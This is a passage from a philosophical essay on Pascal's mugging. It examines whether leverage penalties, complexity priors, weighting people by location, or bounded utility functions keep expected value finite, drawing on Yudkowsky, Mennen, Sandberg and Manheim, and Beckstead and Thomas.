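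Limiting a world's value by its sophistication doesn't help with variety. A world containing every possible life has a short description, so its sophistication is also low, and the argument about adding good lives still applies. Such a limit stops noise from raising the maximum value, but it allows almost no increase in value as good lives become more numerous and more varied.

**Organic unity** is closer to what Aquinas and Leibniz had in mind. Robert Nozick proposed in *Philosophical Explanations* (1981) that something has intrinsic value to the degree that it unifies diverse material. The more diverse the material and the tighter the unity, the greater the value. A painting can unify many colours and shapes, and an organism unifies many parts and processes. Noise is diverse but not unified, while a thousand copies of Virgil are unified but have no diversity among them.

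The world of every possible life is extremely diverse, and whether it has organic unity depends on what unifies things. If a common rule is enough, this world is very unified, because one short program generates everything in it. Value would then be greatest when a short description covers a great variety, so it would outgrow description length, which the cap forbids. If unity requires the parts to affect one another, as the parts of an organism do, the world of every possible life is only a list of separate lives and has little unity. But a short program can also produce interacting parts. It could start with simple laws of nature and let a large population evolve, with friendships, institutions and a shared history. Making that world bigger might take only a few more bits.

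Nozick didn't give a formula for organic unity, so nobody can prove how fast it grows. Organic unity matches people's judgements about noise and copies better than K does. But it doesn't tie value to the length of a description, and on either interpretation a world with a short description could have a great deal of value.

### Minds of limited size and minds that can grow

The most promising part of the proposal is the claim that a life adds value only if it is not a copy of another. For someone who values lives this way, whether expected utility is finite depends on how many different lives are possible.

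If the size of minds and the length of lives are both limited, there are finitely many distinct lives, so value is bounded and its expectation is finite. (Limiting only the size of minds isn't enough, because a mind with finitely many states can go through them in infinitely many orders, unless we count distinct moments of experience instead of lives.) But this bound depends on the number of possible lives, not on the length of a world's description. It is also at least 2^1,000,000, as the woman with the coin tosses showed, so the passer-by would still give her the five dollars.

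If minds can grow, there is no limit to the number of distinct good lives. A program can check whether two recorded lives are the same, so it can count the distinct good lives in a world, at least for kinds of life that it recognises as good. The count is therefore computable and unbounded, so De Blanc's theorem applies. A world containing every version of a life that varies in n binary ways has a prior of at least about 2^−C / n^2 and is worth 2^n. If C is 10^15 bits, this world adds more than 1 to the expected value once n reaches 10^15 + 100, and each further increase of 1 in n almost doubles that amount. The expected value is therefore infinite whether a person counts every copy or gives copies no weight.

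## Lowering the probability of large effects instead of limiting value

Discounting copies leaves expected value infinite if minds can grow. Another repair gives less weight to cases in which one person's choice affects an enormous number of others, without limiting value. komponisto called it wishful thinking to give a world less probability because so much is at stake in it. But in the 2007 discussion of *Pascal's Mugging*, the economist Robin Hanson suggested a different reason for doubt, which is that what happens to a great many people probably has little to do with what any random person claims to be able to bring about. Yudkowsky added that if 3^^^^3 people exist, they can't all have sole control over one another's existence.

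### The leverage penalty

Suppose a world contains M people, and each person's fate is controlled by at most one of them. Then at most M/N people can each control N fates, so a person picked at random has at most a 1/N chance of being one of them. In his 2013 post *Pascal’s Muggle*, Yudkowsky allows up to ten people to share responsibility for an event and up to ten events to determine a person's fate, which raises the limit to 100/N. He calls this reduction in probability a leverage penalty.

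The penalty applies to the passer-by's place in a world. It makes it improbable that she, out of everyone in a world with 3^^^3 people, is the person on whom the rest depend. The world itself keeps its ordinary prior, whereas steeper priors over worlds would make it improbable. The penalty assumes that she should reason as if she were a random member of the population, a principle called the self-sampling assumption.

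Suppose a world in which one person controls N fates has a prior of about 2^−K(N), ignoring fixed costs such as the stranger's powers. The expected number of people whose fates depend on her is then

sum over N of N × (1/N) × 2^−K(N) = sum over N of 2^−K(N) ≤ 1

The two Ns cancel, and the remaining sum is at most 1 by Kraft's inequality. Since the sum starts out finite, no finite amount of evidence can make it infinite.

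The penalty alone doesn't make the sum finite. Without the factor 2^−K(N), every N would contribute 1 and the sum would be infinite. Yudkowsky imagines someone who gives the stranger's promise to save 3^^^3 people a probability of exactly 1/3^^^3, so that five dollars saves one life on average. He then asks whether the stranger would save 3^^^3/500 people for a penny. The probability is now 500/3^^^3, so the penny also saves one life on average.

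### Ignoring the torn sky

In Yudkowsky's "Pascal's Muggle", a stranger offers to save a googolplex lives, which is 10 to the power of 10^100. A passer-by refuses because she puts the chance of having such an effect at about one in a googolplex. She still refuses after the stranger tears open the sky and people in the next street scream, because she would need about 10^100 bits of evidence to overcome her prior, far more than human senses can take in. Even the chance that her neurons have rearranged themselves to fake the scene is greater than one in a googolplex.

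The same reasoning can also go wrong in cases that don't involve magic. In one example, a physicist's colleague finds simple equations that fit all the telescope data on dark energy. If the equations are right, future people could use dark energy for computing and create about a googolplex people. That future depends on whether people alive today destroy themselves, so the physicist concludes that the equations must be wrong. In 2007, a reader pointed out that Hanson's idea would commit an AI to Brandon Carter's doomsday argument, which infers from our early place in history that humanity probably doesn't have a vast future.

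Yudkowsky thinks evidence can easily overcome the penalty at the scale of the known universe. Suppose the galaxies within reach could support 10^80 centuries of life, and that this depends on the hundred billion humans who have lived on Earth. He puts the prior chance of being in their position at about 10^−68, which only 226 bits of evidence would overcome. Looking around a room provides far more than that, because hardly anyone else in such a universe has the experiences of an early human.

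If the stranger offers to save 3^^^3 lives, no possible evidence would convince the passer-by, but evidence might still make her pay. Suppose the torn sky is a billion times more likely if he is honest than if he is lying. Her probability that he is honest rises from 1/3^^^3 to about 10^9/3^^^3, and multiplying this by 3^^^3 lives gives an expected billion lives saved for five dollars. So she hands over the money, though she is still practically certain that he is lying. The amount she would pay depends on the strength of the evidence and not on the number of lives he names.

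The figure of a billion leaves out the complexity penalty. If the stranger's powers and offer take 10,000 bits to describe, as before, the torn sky raises the expected number of lives only to about 5 × 10^−3002. It would take about 10,000 bits of evidence to make the offer worth one life. Yudkowsky estimates that the eyes send the brain about a megabit a second, so a stranger with real powers could provide that much evidence quickly.

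Yudkowsky finds this answer suspiciously clever. If the sky really opened, he says, he would decide that his prior had been wrong and start listening. The stranger in his dialogue replies, with good reason, that anyone who would be persuaded by that evidence should already consider the offer at least as probable as seeing the evidence. Yudkowsky puts the probability of seeing it at no less than 1 in 10^(10^26), and multiplying 3^^^3 by a probability that small hardly reduces it.

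Yudkowsky admits that his position is incoherent, but thinks this is acceptable for a mind with limited computing power. Someone might give a theorem a 50% chance, then 91% after seeing a lemma that leads to it, although the theorem followed from her axioms all along. This excuses mistakes in estimating how complex a scenario is, but it is less convincing for the factor of 1/N, which is easy to calculate. To revise that factor, someone would have to find a fault in the counting argument.

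### Copies that choose together

In *Against the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Penalty*, Alex Mennen (2017) rejects both the leverage penalty and the view it is meant to protect, that value is proportional to the number of good lives. On that view, a 10% chance of a civilisation of 10^102 happy people, with a 90% chance of immediate extinction, is ten times as good as 10^100 happy people for certain. Mennen expects almost everyone to call that gamble crazy. A reader suggested that extinction might carry an extra penalty, but, as Mennen replied, a large enough population would outweigh any fixed penalty.

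Mennen argues against the leverage penalty by considering a policy that all copies of a person follow. Suppose a world contains 3^^^3 copies of the passer-by, and their lives depend on what one of them does when a real "Matrix Lord" approaches her. The penalty makes it improbable that any particular copy is the one he approaches, but it doesn't make the world itself improbable. In that world, a policy of paying him saves 3^^^3 lives.

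Some readers responded by proposing a more likely world with just as many copies but no Matrix Lords, only impostors who approach one copy in 10^10. In that world, an enormous number of copies would each lose five dollars by paying, which makes paying a bad idea overall. In *More on the Linear Utility Hypothesis and the Leverage Prior*, Mennen accepts the comparison and extends it. If N is 3^^^3, there might instead be N^2 copies, of whom N meet a real Matrix Lord who controls N lives, which would make paying better. But there might also be N^2 copies and only impostors, or N^3 copies and N^2 real Matrix Lords, and so on. Mennen compares the result to the series 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 + ..., which does not converge.

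This is compatible with the finite sum above, because that sum counts only the effects of one person's choice. In the world with N^2 copies, each copy has a 1/N chance of meeting a Matrix Lord who controls N lives, so each saves one life on average. But all N^2 copies follow the policy, so together they save N^2 lives on average. The factor of 1/N no longer limits the total, and the world's prior still depends only on K(N).

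A defender of the penalty could say that each copy should consider only her own choice. Mennen replies with a smaller example. A world has either one person or two, with equal probability, and everyone in it may bet that there are two. Each bettor wins $1 if there are two people and loses $x if there is one. If everyone's money counts equally, the expected total is half of $2 minus half of $x, so the bet is good for any x below 2. Someone who cares about the total should therefore bet as if the larger world were twice as probable as the smaller one. Those are the odds under a rival principle, the self-indication assumption. Under self-sampling, the two worlds remain equally probable.

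So people who value lives in proportion to their number have a reason to bet by self-indication, which removes the penalty by favouring worlds with more people. Self-indication doesn't give them a usable alternative either, because to find the probability that a stranger is honest, they would have to divide the expected number of people who meet honest strangers by the expected number who meet any such stranger, and both can be infinite. This is a serious objection to the penalty, whose main attraction is that it seems to let value keep rising in proportion to lives.

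### Harms that the penalty misses

In Nick Tarleton's version, the stranger threatens 3^^^^3 units of disutility and need not mention any people. If one mind can suffer that much, there is nobody else the passer-by might have been, so there is no number of people to divide the probability by. Another reader in the 2007 discussion described a giant mind whose death would be as bad as 3^^^^3 human deaths.

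Yudkowsky's later version of the penalty covers some of these cases by counting causal nodes, the elements of a world's network of causes and effects, instead of people. A life that lasts 3^^^3 years contains at least that many nodes, so being at the one point that determines the rest is improbable. But this version fails if a single node can hold unlimited value, or if value grows faster than the number of nodes. For example, N people have about N^2/2 possible friendships. If someone values a community by that number, the terms of the sum are about N/2 × 2^−K(N), and the sum diverges.

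A comment on *Pascal's Muggle* describes what looks like another exception, but the original counting argument still holds. A Matrix Lord runs simulations one after another. In each run, he offers selected people the chance to pay five dollars to keep one dust speck out of one person's eye in each of the next googolplex runs. Since this could happen in every run, people with a huge effect would be common. But people in a googolplex earlier runs could then each have prevented a separate speck in the same later run. That run would need room for a googolplex specks, which is impossible if it has an ordinary number of people and each can suffer only a limited amount.

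Beings that matter but make no choices are a bigger problem. A reader in 2007 replaced the stranger's human victims with 3^^^^^3 pigs in a factory farm. If the passer-by reasons as a random member of the group that can make such decisions, the pigs aren't in the group and don't lower her probability. *The trouble with unbounded utility functions* interprets the penalty as the universal prior plus self-sampling, and notes that it works only if moral worth requires agency. Kaarel wonders whether this could be an argument that moral worth does require agency. That would be a strange argument, because whether a pig's pain matters shouldn't depend on whether a sum converges. Including pigs among the things she might have been restores the penalty, but then we have to explain why she should reason as a random member of that particular group.

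### Weighting people by how easily they can be located

Wei Dai proposed a different change in the same 2007 discussion. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every possible result of a measurement happens in some branch of reality, and Dai thought people should value their future selves in proportion to the weights of the branches. He extended this idea to everyone by giving each person a weight of 2^−L, where L is the total length in bits of the person's description. The description consists of a program for the person's universe and the information needed to find the person in it.

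Self-delimiting descriptions obey Kraft's inequality, so the weights of all possible people add up to at most 1. If the value of each life is between −b and b, the weighted total is also between −b and b. The weights already include the description of the universe, so they replace the prior. If the stranger's world takes 10,000 bits to describe, the total weight of all his victims is at most 5 × 10^−3011, whether there are a thousand of them or 3^^^^3.

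One objection in the thread was that adding a very happy person to a universe of 100 slightly happier people might make things worse by reducing the weight of the first 100. Dai said it wouldn't. If coordinates in space and time locate each person, a newcomer doesn't make anyone else's coordinates longer. This answer is right for coordinates, but not if people share a fixed total weight equally. In that case, if the first 100 each have happiness 10 and the newcomer has 8, the weighted value falls from 10 to about 9.98.

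Yudkowsky asked whether the value of his life shrinks as the universe expands and his location takes more bits to specify. Dai answered that everyone's weight shrinks by the same factor, so no choices change. Yudkowsky then imagined an enormous arrow in orbit pointing at him, which would let a very simple program find him. Dai thought this was more serious, though the arrow would raise the weights of Yudkowsky's neighbours by almost as much. But the weights of people far from the arrow would stay the same while his rose.

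Komponisto's cap allows a world more value when its description is longer, whereas Dai's weights halve how much a person's life counts for each additional bit needed to locate that person. Someone whose location takes 100 more bits to specify than another person's counts about 10^30 times less, even if their lives are equally good.

The choice of programming language could also make that much difference. Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, had already objected to treating one such measure as objective, because there are infinitely many universal machines and no known reason to prefer any of them. Enough data can correct a poor choice of language when the weights are used for prediction, but not when they determine whose life matters.

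### Fitting probabilities to the answer

The counting argument behind the leverage penalty is valid for any finite world, and would be even if nobody had thought of the mugging. The first comment on *Pascal's Muggle* was therefore too harsh in calling the penalty a kludge that patches two theories which don't work together. The penalty is also no reason to skip checking real dangers. The early nuclear physicists knew they were working on the bomb, which was ample evidence to overcome odds of a few billion to one against being in that position.

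The argument shows that only a limited number of people can have great influence. Turning that limit into a prior requires self-sampling, a choice of group, and a limit on the value of each node, and these rest more on the appeal to convergence. To show that the complexity and leverage penalties are consistent, Yudkowsky imagines a multiverse in which each universe receives an amount of "magical reality fluid" that depends on its complexity and divides it among its causal nodes. He chose the name to mark his own confusion, and he says he was motivated partly by the fact that this picture makes the sum converge. When a reader asked why decision theory should constrain physics, he replied that it is at least plausible that reality has to converge too. The picture shows that the two penalties are compatible, but it doesn't give a reason to believe them.

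Dai was also sceptical of his own proposal, but argued that the mathematics requires some discount on people, so the only question is which. That is true if value is a sum over people with no limit on their number. Mennen agrees that a finite measure would make expected utilities converge, but sees no strong reason to think that a physically real one exists. An infinite universe might be the same everywhere, in which case no finite amount of information could pick out any place in it. Mennen also asks why, if the measure is only a preference, anyone should care so much more about an experience in one place than about the same experience in another. Such a preference would also limit value, which the proposal was meant to avoid, since the weighted total never exceeds b. Each person's share of that total would depend on how easily a program can find that person.

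## Bounded value: what it solves and what it costs

A bounded utility function limits value more directly than Dai's weights do. If |U(x)| is at most B for every world x, then

|sum of P(x) × U(x)| ≤ B × (sum of P(x)) ≤ B

because probabilities add up to at most 1. This holds under any prior, before and after any evidence. It also limits what the stranger can achieve. The best and worst worlds differ by at most 2B, so if the passer-by gives his story a probability of p, paying him is worth at most 2Bp to her.

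None of this shows that anyone's values are bounded. The case for a bound has to come from somewhere else, such as the bets people refuse, the limits of physics, or the value of additional lives.

### Refused bets

In the discussion of *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, jsteinhardt asked readers to forget about priors and utility functions and imagine the worst thing that could happen, which might include infinitely many people being tortured forever. Suppose someone has worked out that this will happen with probability 10^−100 unless she pays five dollars. If she would rather keep the money, the outcome is less than 10^100 times as bad as losing five dollars. jsteinhardt used the same reasoning in an example with 10^−500.

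A commenter objected that an unbounded utility function has no worst outcome. jsteinhardt then restated the claim to cover every outcome, saying that none is so bad that a person would pay five dollars to remove a 10^−100 chance of it. This claim limits how bad outcomes can be, and a matching claim about good outcomes limits how good they can be.

komponisto asked why anyone should assume this. For someone who maximises expected utility, refusing every such bet is the same thing as having a bound of 10^100 times the value of five dollars, so the premise restates the conclusion. komponisto thought there might be things bad enough to justify paying, but that their prior probabilities were below 10^−100 and a stranger's threat wouldn't raise them that far.

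The argument could still be useful if the premise had independent support. Particular refusals don't support it, since any finite list of them is compatible with an unbounded utility function. jsteinhardt defended it by claiming that things with a probability of 10^−100 don't happen (or, if that figure is too high, things with a probability of 10^(−10^100)). But whenever someone tosses a coin 333 times, the exact sequence that comes up had a probability of about 6 × 10^−101. Perhaps jsteinhardt meant events named in advance. Even so, this would be a reason to ignore improbable events whatever their value, not to think that value has a limit.

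In the same discussion, Scott Alexander described an "inverse lottery" to show the danger of ignoring small probabilities. Anyone who takes one of its ten million tickets receives a dollar, but the holder of the winning ticket owes fifteen million dollars. Someone who treats one in ten million as zero will take a ticket and lose 50 cents on average. A probability of 10^−100 is far smaller, but "it won't happen" provides no threshold below which a probability can be ignored.

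jsteinhardt eventually settled for a weaker claim. There is nothing inherently wrong with an unbounded utility function, but it can't describe a human being, because most people who profess to have one would have refused the trades it implies before they read about expected utility. The commenter wedrifid more or less agreed, and thought that their own utility function was probably bounded, though not because a bound defeats the mugger. That seems the right way to hold the view. It makes the bound a guess about psychology, which a refused bet supports only weakly.

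### Limits from physics

*What is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Sandberg and Manheim, 2021) argues that if current physics is roughly right, anyone's decisions can affect only a finite amount of value.

The argument begins with economic growth. At 2% a year, the world's output would be 10^860 times its present level after 100,000 years. Because nothing travels faster than light, people could spread through little more than the Milky Way in that time. Even if they turned the galaxy's entire mass into 4 × 10^40 people who needed no air or food, and each produced a googol (10^100) dollars of value a year, growth over the whole period would average only about 0.3% a year. In the longer run, the space a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and growth at any steady percentage rate eventually outpaces that.

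This calculation limits the rate of growth, but the total depends on how much value one person can produce, and a googol dollars is an arbitrary figure. Sandberg and Manheim also make a more general argument by counting possible arrangements of matter. The universe's expansion is accelerating, so people can never affect anything that is now more than about 14.5 billion light-years away. Matter eventually decays, and a finite region can store only a finite amount of information. They put the capacity of the Milky Way at 10^134 bits, which allows 2^(10^134) arrangements. They also estimate that the whole visible universe has about e^(10^123) states, which is fewer. The two figures can't both be right, but both are finite. If there are finitely many possible worlds and each has a finite value, there is a highest and a lowest value.

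The argument also covers some preferences that look infinite. Someone might say that no number of bananas is worth a human life. The mass of the Milky Way would make only about 2 × 10^43 bananas, so valuing a life at one banana more than that gives the same ranking. This works only when outcomes are certain. At that valuation, gaining one banana would justify a 1 in 10^44 chance of a death, and a person who puts life above any number of bananas would reject that trade.

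Having finitely many worlds bounds their value but doesn't determine how high the bound is, so a utility function could still give one of them a value of 3^^^^3. Sandberg and Manheim reply that any value used in a decision needs a physical representation, and 10^134 bits can store whole numbers only up to about 2^(10^134), which lies between a tower of four 3s and a tower of five. They recognise that other notations can express larger numbers, but only by leaving out some smaller ones. The number of bits limits how many different values can be represented but not how large they can be, since a program for 3^^^3 can be written in 77 characters.

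Sandberg and Manheim also argue that decisions should ignore extremely small probabilities. In their example, Robert turns down a certain dollar for a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion, which implies that he values the larger sum about 10^100 times as much. If he won, a bank statement wouldn't convince him, because forgery would be far more likely. Even evidence that favoured the win by 10^50 to 1 would leave him almost sure that he hadn't won. They find it absurd to choose something one could never believe had happened, and suggest ignoring any probability smaller than 1/N, where N is the number of states of the visible universe.

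The 333 coin tosses show a gap in this argument. Anyone who reads a careful record of the tosses will believe it, although the sequence was as improbable as Robert's win. Forgery would explain Robert's bank statement, but no comparable error would produce that exact sequence of tosses. So a tiny prior doesn't by itself make an event unbelievable. The minimum probability of e^(−10^123) doesn't stop the mugger either, since multiplying it by 3^^^^3 still gives an enormous number.

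Sandberg and Manheim can't rule out that current physics is wrong in a way that allows infinite value. They reply that new theories usually refine old ones and have tended to add limits, as relativity and quantum mechanics did. But they concede in their conclusion that any probability of a mistake makes the expected value infinite. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *the upper limit of value*, one reader put the chance that physics allows infinities at more than 0.1%. A rule that ignores tiny probabilities wouldn't exclude a chance that large.

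This difficulty is hard to avoid in Pascal's mugging because the stranger claims to have powers from outside the simulation, where our physics may not apply. The space of possibilities is also finite only because of how our universe happens to be. *Bounds on the rates of growth and convergence of all physical processes* (2024) grants that the part of the universe we can affect may have finitely many possibilities, but points out that we can always ask what would have happened if the limits had been larger. An agent that gives those larger worlds some probability needs a utility for each of them. The one-line proof requires B to apply to every world in the prior, but our physics can provide a B only for worlds that obey it.

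### Additional lives that count for less

Population ethics offers a reason to bound value in any universe. If the value of a population is the total wellbeing of its members, for any number of excellent lives there is some much larger number of lives barely worth living that would be better. Derek Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). One way to avoid it is to let additional lives add less and less value. Thomas Hurka argued in 1983 that another person adds more value to a small population than to a large one. In 1989, Yew-Kwang Ng discussed a formula that multiplies average wellbeing by a function f(N) of the number of people, where f rises more and more slowly.

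Diminishing value isn't enough for a bound, since the logarithm also rises more and more slowly and has no limit. But f can level off. A simple function that does so is

v(N) = N / (N + 10 billion)

| Number of good lives | v(N) |
|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.09 |
| 10 billion | 0.5 |
| 100 billion | 0.91 |
| 1 trillion | 0.99 |
| 3^^^3 | less than 1 |

Multiplying by the average has a serious drawback. Suppose a trillion people have a wellbeing of 100 each, so v is already close to its limit. Adding a trillion people at 50 lowers the average to 75, while adding a million people at −100 lowers it only to about 99.9998. The formula therefore ranks adding a million miserable lives above adding a trillion fairly good ones.

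Theodore Sider's 1991 theory, geometrism, doesn't have this problem. It lists the good lives from best to worst and multiplies their wellbeing by 1, k, k^2 and so on, where k is slightly below 1. It does the same for bad lives, starting with the worst. Adding a good life never lowers the total, and if no life's wellbeing exceeds w, the good lives together are worth at most w/(1 − k). But the theory favours inequality. If k is 0.9, two people with wellbeing 5 are worth 5 + 4.5 = 9.5, while one with 9 and one with 1 are worth 9 + 0.9 = 9.9.

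All of these theories limit how much the number of lives can matter but not how much one life can matter, so Tarleton's stranger could still threaten a single mind with 3^^^^3 units of disutility. Bounding utility also requires a separate limit on each person's wellbeing.

A bound is harder to defend for suffering, because few people find it plausible that the badness of agony levels off as more people suffer it. Parfit considered a view that limits the value of good lives but not the badness of suffering. Suppose that one person in every ten billion is in agony and everyone else has a good life. If the population grows in the same proportions, then on this view the value of the good lives approaches its limit while the badness of the suffering keeps adding up, so a large enough world is terrible. Parfit called this kind of consequence the Absurd Conclusion.

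Capping both the good and the bad doesn't solve the problem if the caps are separate. If we apply v separately to the number of good lives and the number of agonised ones, then subtract the second result from the first, a world of ten billion people is worth about 0.5. A world of 10^30 people in the same proportions has 10^20 people in agony, so both terms are almost 1 and the world is worth about 10^−10. If we instead subtract the number of agonised lives from the number of good ones and then apply v, the larger world is worth almost 1.

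With a single cap of this kind, making a good future larger soon adds almost no value. Sandberg and Manheim quote the philosopher William MacAskill, who expects humanity to achieve close to nothing compared with the best possible future, because he thinks that future is a narrow target. Suppose the best future contains 4 × 10^40 good lives and humanity reaches 1% of that. If value is proportional to lives, humanity loses 99% of the possible value, and a 2% chance of the best future is better than a certainty of the smaller one. Under v, the smaller future is worth only about one part in 10^28 less than the best. Someone with these values should care whether the future is good, but hardly at all whether it fills one galaxy or a hundred.

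### The devil's tickets

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person whom God has given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. Each further exchange again multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, the person holds a ticket for 10^50,000 years that is almost certain to fail.

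Beckstead and Thomas show that every theory has to accept one of three things:

- **Recklessness:** for any certain gain, however good, some finite gain is large enough that even a minute chance of it is better.
- **Timidity:** at some point, no increase in the gain can make up for a slight decrease in its probability.
- **Intransitivity:** A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

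For people who maximise expected value, recklessness means value has no upper limit, and timidity means it has one. The table compares a person who values every year equally with one who values n years at n / (n + 1 million), which never exceeds 1.

| Exchanges | Years | Probability | Expected years | Expected utility with the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.000001 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.997 | 997 | 0.001 |
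| 9 | 1 billion | 0.99104 | 991 million | 0.99005 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 0.99004 | 9.9 billion | 0.98995 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | 2 × 10^−22 | 2 × 10^49,978 | 2 × 10^−22 |

The first person makes every exchange and dies that night. The second stops after nine and very probably lives for a billion years. But she then turns down ten times as many years to avoid a 0.1% drop in probability. She would turn down even 3^^^3 years, because a billion years already gives her more than 99.9% of the maximum possible value.

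Someone could instead reject transitivity, accepting each exchange while still preferring the first ticket to the last. But then she would also pay to trade the last ticket for the first, and the devil could repeat the exchanges.

Beckstead and Thomas have a second argument against timidity. A raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a machine that saves 1,000 people. An improved machine saves 10,000, but 1% of the time it fails and saves only 999. The next one saves 100,000, or 998 if it fails. Each machine seems clearly better than the last. After a thousand improvements, the machine saves 10^1003 people when it works and nobody when it fails. So a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people should be better than a 10% chance of saving 1,000, but a sufficiently timid theory denies this.

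Anyone who maximises the expected value of v(N) has to reject one of the improvements. The first she rejects is the twentieth, which raises the number saved from 10^22 to 10^23 when the machine works and lowers it from 981 to 980 when it fails. She judges that a 9.9% chance of saving 9 × 10^22 more people isn't worth a 0.1% chance of saving one fewer.

A bound on badness has the opposite effect, and Beckstead and Thomas find it even less plausible. If N deaths have a badness of v(N), a hundred billion deaths have a badness of 0.91, while a 90% chance of 3^^^^3 deaths has an expected badness of 0.90, so someone with these values would choose the 90% chance. But the passer-by needs this bound, because the stranger is threatening to kill people.

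Her defender can reply that nobody has reliable intuitions about numbers like 10^23. But Beckstead and Thomas raise a similar doubt in defence of recklessness, so the doubt doesn't favour either side. She could also choose a much higher bound, which would move the strange choices far beyond anything she will ever face but would make her easier to mug.

Other ways to avoid recklessness are no better. In one well-known theory of risk aversion, a chance p of gaining y is worth r(p) × u(y), where r gives less weight to small probabilities. This value still grows without limit if u does, so the theory doesn't prevent recklessness. Ignoring probabilities below a threshold prevents it, but then a chance just below the threshold of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance just above it of creating one life.

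### What happens in distant galaxies

If a bound applies to the total value of the world, a good deed's value depends on how much value already exists. Beckstead and Thomas think it implausible that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would matter very little because wonderful things happened long ago in remote galaxies.

Bounding value wouldn't change choices if it shrank the value of every option equally, but under uncertainty it can shrink some more than others. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a distant galaxy contains 10^24 happy people, and otherwise it is empty. An agent here has two options. The first creates 10^36 happy people if the distant galaxy is inhabited. The second creates 10^24 happy people in one particular case where the galaxy is empty, which has a probability of 10^−14. The first option creates a trillion times as many people with ten trillion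 times the probability. But if the galaxy is inhabited, v is already within 10^−14 of its limit, so the first option adds at most 10^−15 to the expectation of v. The second adds about 10^−14, so the agent chooses it.

Beckstead and Thomas give a less exotic case. Everyone in a utopia has an excellent life, and historical records show that past generations did too, but there is a slight chance that those generations falsified the records to hide a terrible past. One policy would modestly benefit everyone alive if the records are true, while another would give a similar benefit to only a few people, and only if the records are false. A bounded view can favour the second policy, because if the past was good, the world's value is already so close to the bound that further benefits add almost nothing. So a bound doesn't prevent long-shot bets and can even cause them.

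One reply is that only the difference an action makes should count. Sandberg and Manheim argue similarly that value beyond anyone's reach is irrelevant to decisions. An agent could then apply v to the number of lives it saves, and distant galaxies would no longer affect the calculation.

This creates a problem when many agents act. Suppose each of a million agents can either save ten billion people for certain or take a separate 40% chance of saving a trillion. The certain option is worth 0.5 to each agent and the gamble about 0.4, so they all choose the certain option and save 10^16 people in total. If they had all gambled, they would almost certainly have saved about 4 × 10^17, forty times as many, because the separate risks nearly cancel out across the group.

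Keeping the bound on the world's total also matters for the mugger. If 10^30 happy people already exist elsewhere, v is almost a straight line for any change much smaller than 10^30. An agent with this function values 10^20 lives at almost exactly 10^20 times one life, so it behaves as if its utility were unbounded in every choice involving numbers like these.

### Muggings that fit under the bound

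A bounded utility function stops the mugger from raising his offer without limit. But as Manfred noted in the discussion of *A Thought on Pascal's Mugging*, a mugging can still succeed if the expected value of paying is high enough within the bound.

How low the bound has to be depends on the probability. If the passer-by is to refuse five dollars whatever the stranger threatens, and she gives his threat a probability of p, the worst outcome can be at most 5/p dollars worse than no harm at all. Alexander suggested valuing a life at $100,000. If deaths count equally until they reach the bound, the limits are:

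| Probability that the threat is real | Highest bound at which she always refuses | The same bound in deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $5 million | 50 |
| 1 in a trillion | $5 trillion | 50 million |
| 10^−20 | $5 × 10^20 | 5 × 10^15 |
| 10^−100 | $5 × 10^100 | 5 × 10^95 |

Someone who thinks the stranger's threats have a one in a trillion chance of being real, and who always refuses him, must think that killing everyone on Earth is no worse than killing 50 million people. To count eight billion deaths in full, she needs a bound of at least $800 trillion. With that bound, she can refuse every threat only if she thinks the chance of each being real is below about 1 in 160 trillion.

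For magical threats, this may not matter much. If the stranger's powers take 10,000 bits to describe, the universal prior assigns them a probability of about 5 × 10^−3011, and even a bound of 10^3000 dollars gives her no reason to pay. The bound matters more when a threat is physically possible, since its probability may be one in a billion, which is far higher.

In the same discussion, Alexander cited a real case, the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that the Large Hadron Collider had a 1 in 50 million chance of destroying the world. With about six billion people alive, that is 120 expected deaths. Other commenters thought the estimate far too high, since cosmic rays cause more energetic collisions all the time. Unless a bound on value is too low to count the deaths of everyone alive, it plays no part in that disagreement, and it shouldn't. When the stakes are real and the probability is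 small but not absurdly small, people have to estimate the probability, and a bound that let them skip the estimate would also make them careless about real catastrophes.

### The price of having no bound

The drawbacks of timidity have to be weighed against those of recklessness, which Beckstead and Thomas show are not limited to expected utility theory. Under any reckless theory, one can build a version of the St Petersburg gamble. Start with some gain x_0. By recklessness, there is a gain x_1 so large that a half chance of it is better than x_0 for certain, then a gain x_2 so large that a quarter chance of it is better than x_1 for certain, and so on. A gamble that gives x_1 with probability 1/2, x_2 with probability 1/4, and so on is, like Lin's ticket, better than every prize it can give. To avoid this conclusion while keeping a reckless theory, one would have to reject the principle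 that a gamble is at least as good as another when it gives at least as much whatever happens.

Reckless theories also lead to an obsession with infinity. If a person prefers a one-in-a-trillion chance of some enormous finite lifespan to a hundred years for certain, she should also prefer the same chance of living forever, since living forever is at least as good as the enormous lifespan. The same reasoning works for any probability above zero and any guaranteed finite lifespan. She would still weigh the size of a finite prize against the chance of getting it, but she would settle for something finite over a chance at an infinite prize only if the infinite prize were proved impossible.

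A bounded utility function avoids both results, but only if the agent is sure that this is the function it should use. Beckstead and Thomas argue that if people handle uncertainty about ethics by maximising expected utility across ethical theories, anyone who gives any credence to a reckless theory must be reckless herself. Suppose someone is 99% confident that the badness of deaths levels off and 1% confident that it doesn't. The stranger's threat then carries 1% of the weight it would have if she were certain that the badness never levels off. With 3^^^^3 deaths at stake, dividing by a hundred doesn't change her decision, so she acts on the view she considers only 1% likely.

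Sandberg and Manheim mention one way out, a proposal by Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt that treats ethical theories as parties in a negotiation, so that no theory can take over the decision just because it assigns higher stakes. Sandberg and Manheim also question risk neutrality about doubts over physics, because the question of which physical laws are true comes up only once, so wins and losses can't average out. The same is true of whether value is bounded. Neither reply determines what the bound should be, but both allow a person to limit how much her doubts affect her choices. To guarantee a finite expectation, she has to bound the utilities she finally acts on, after accounting for those doubts.
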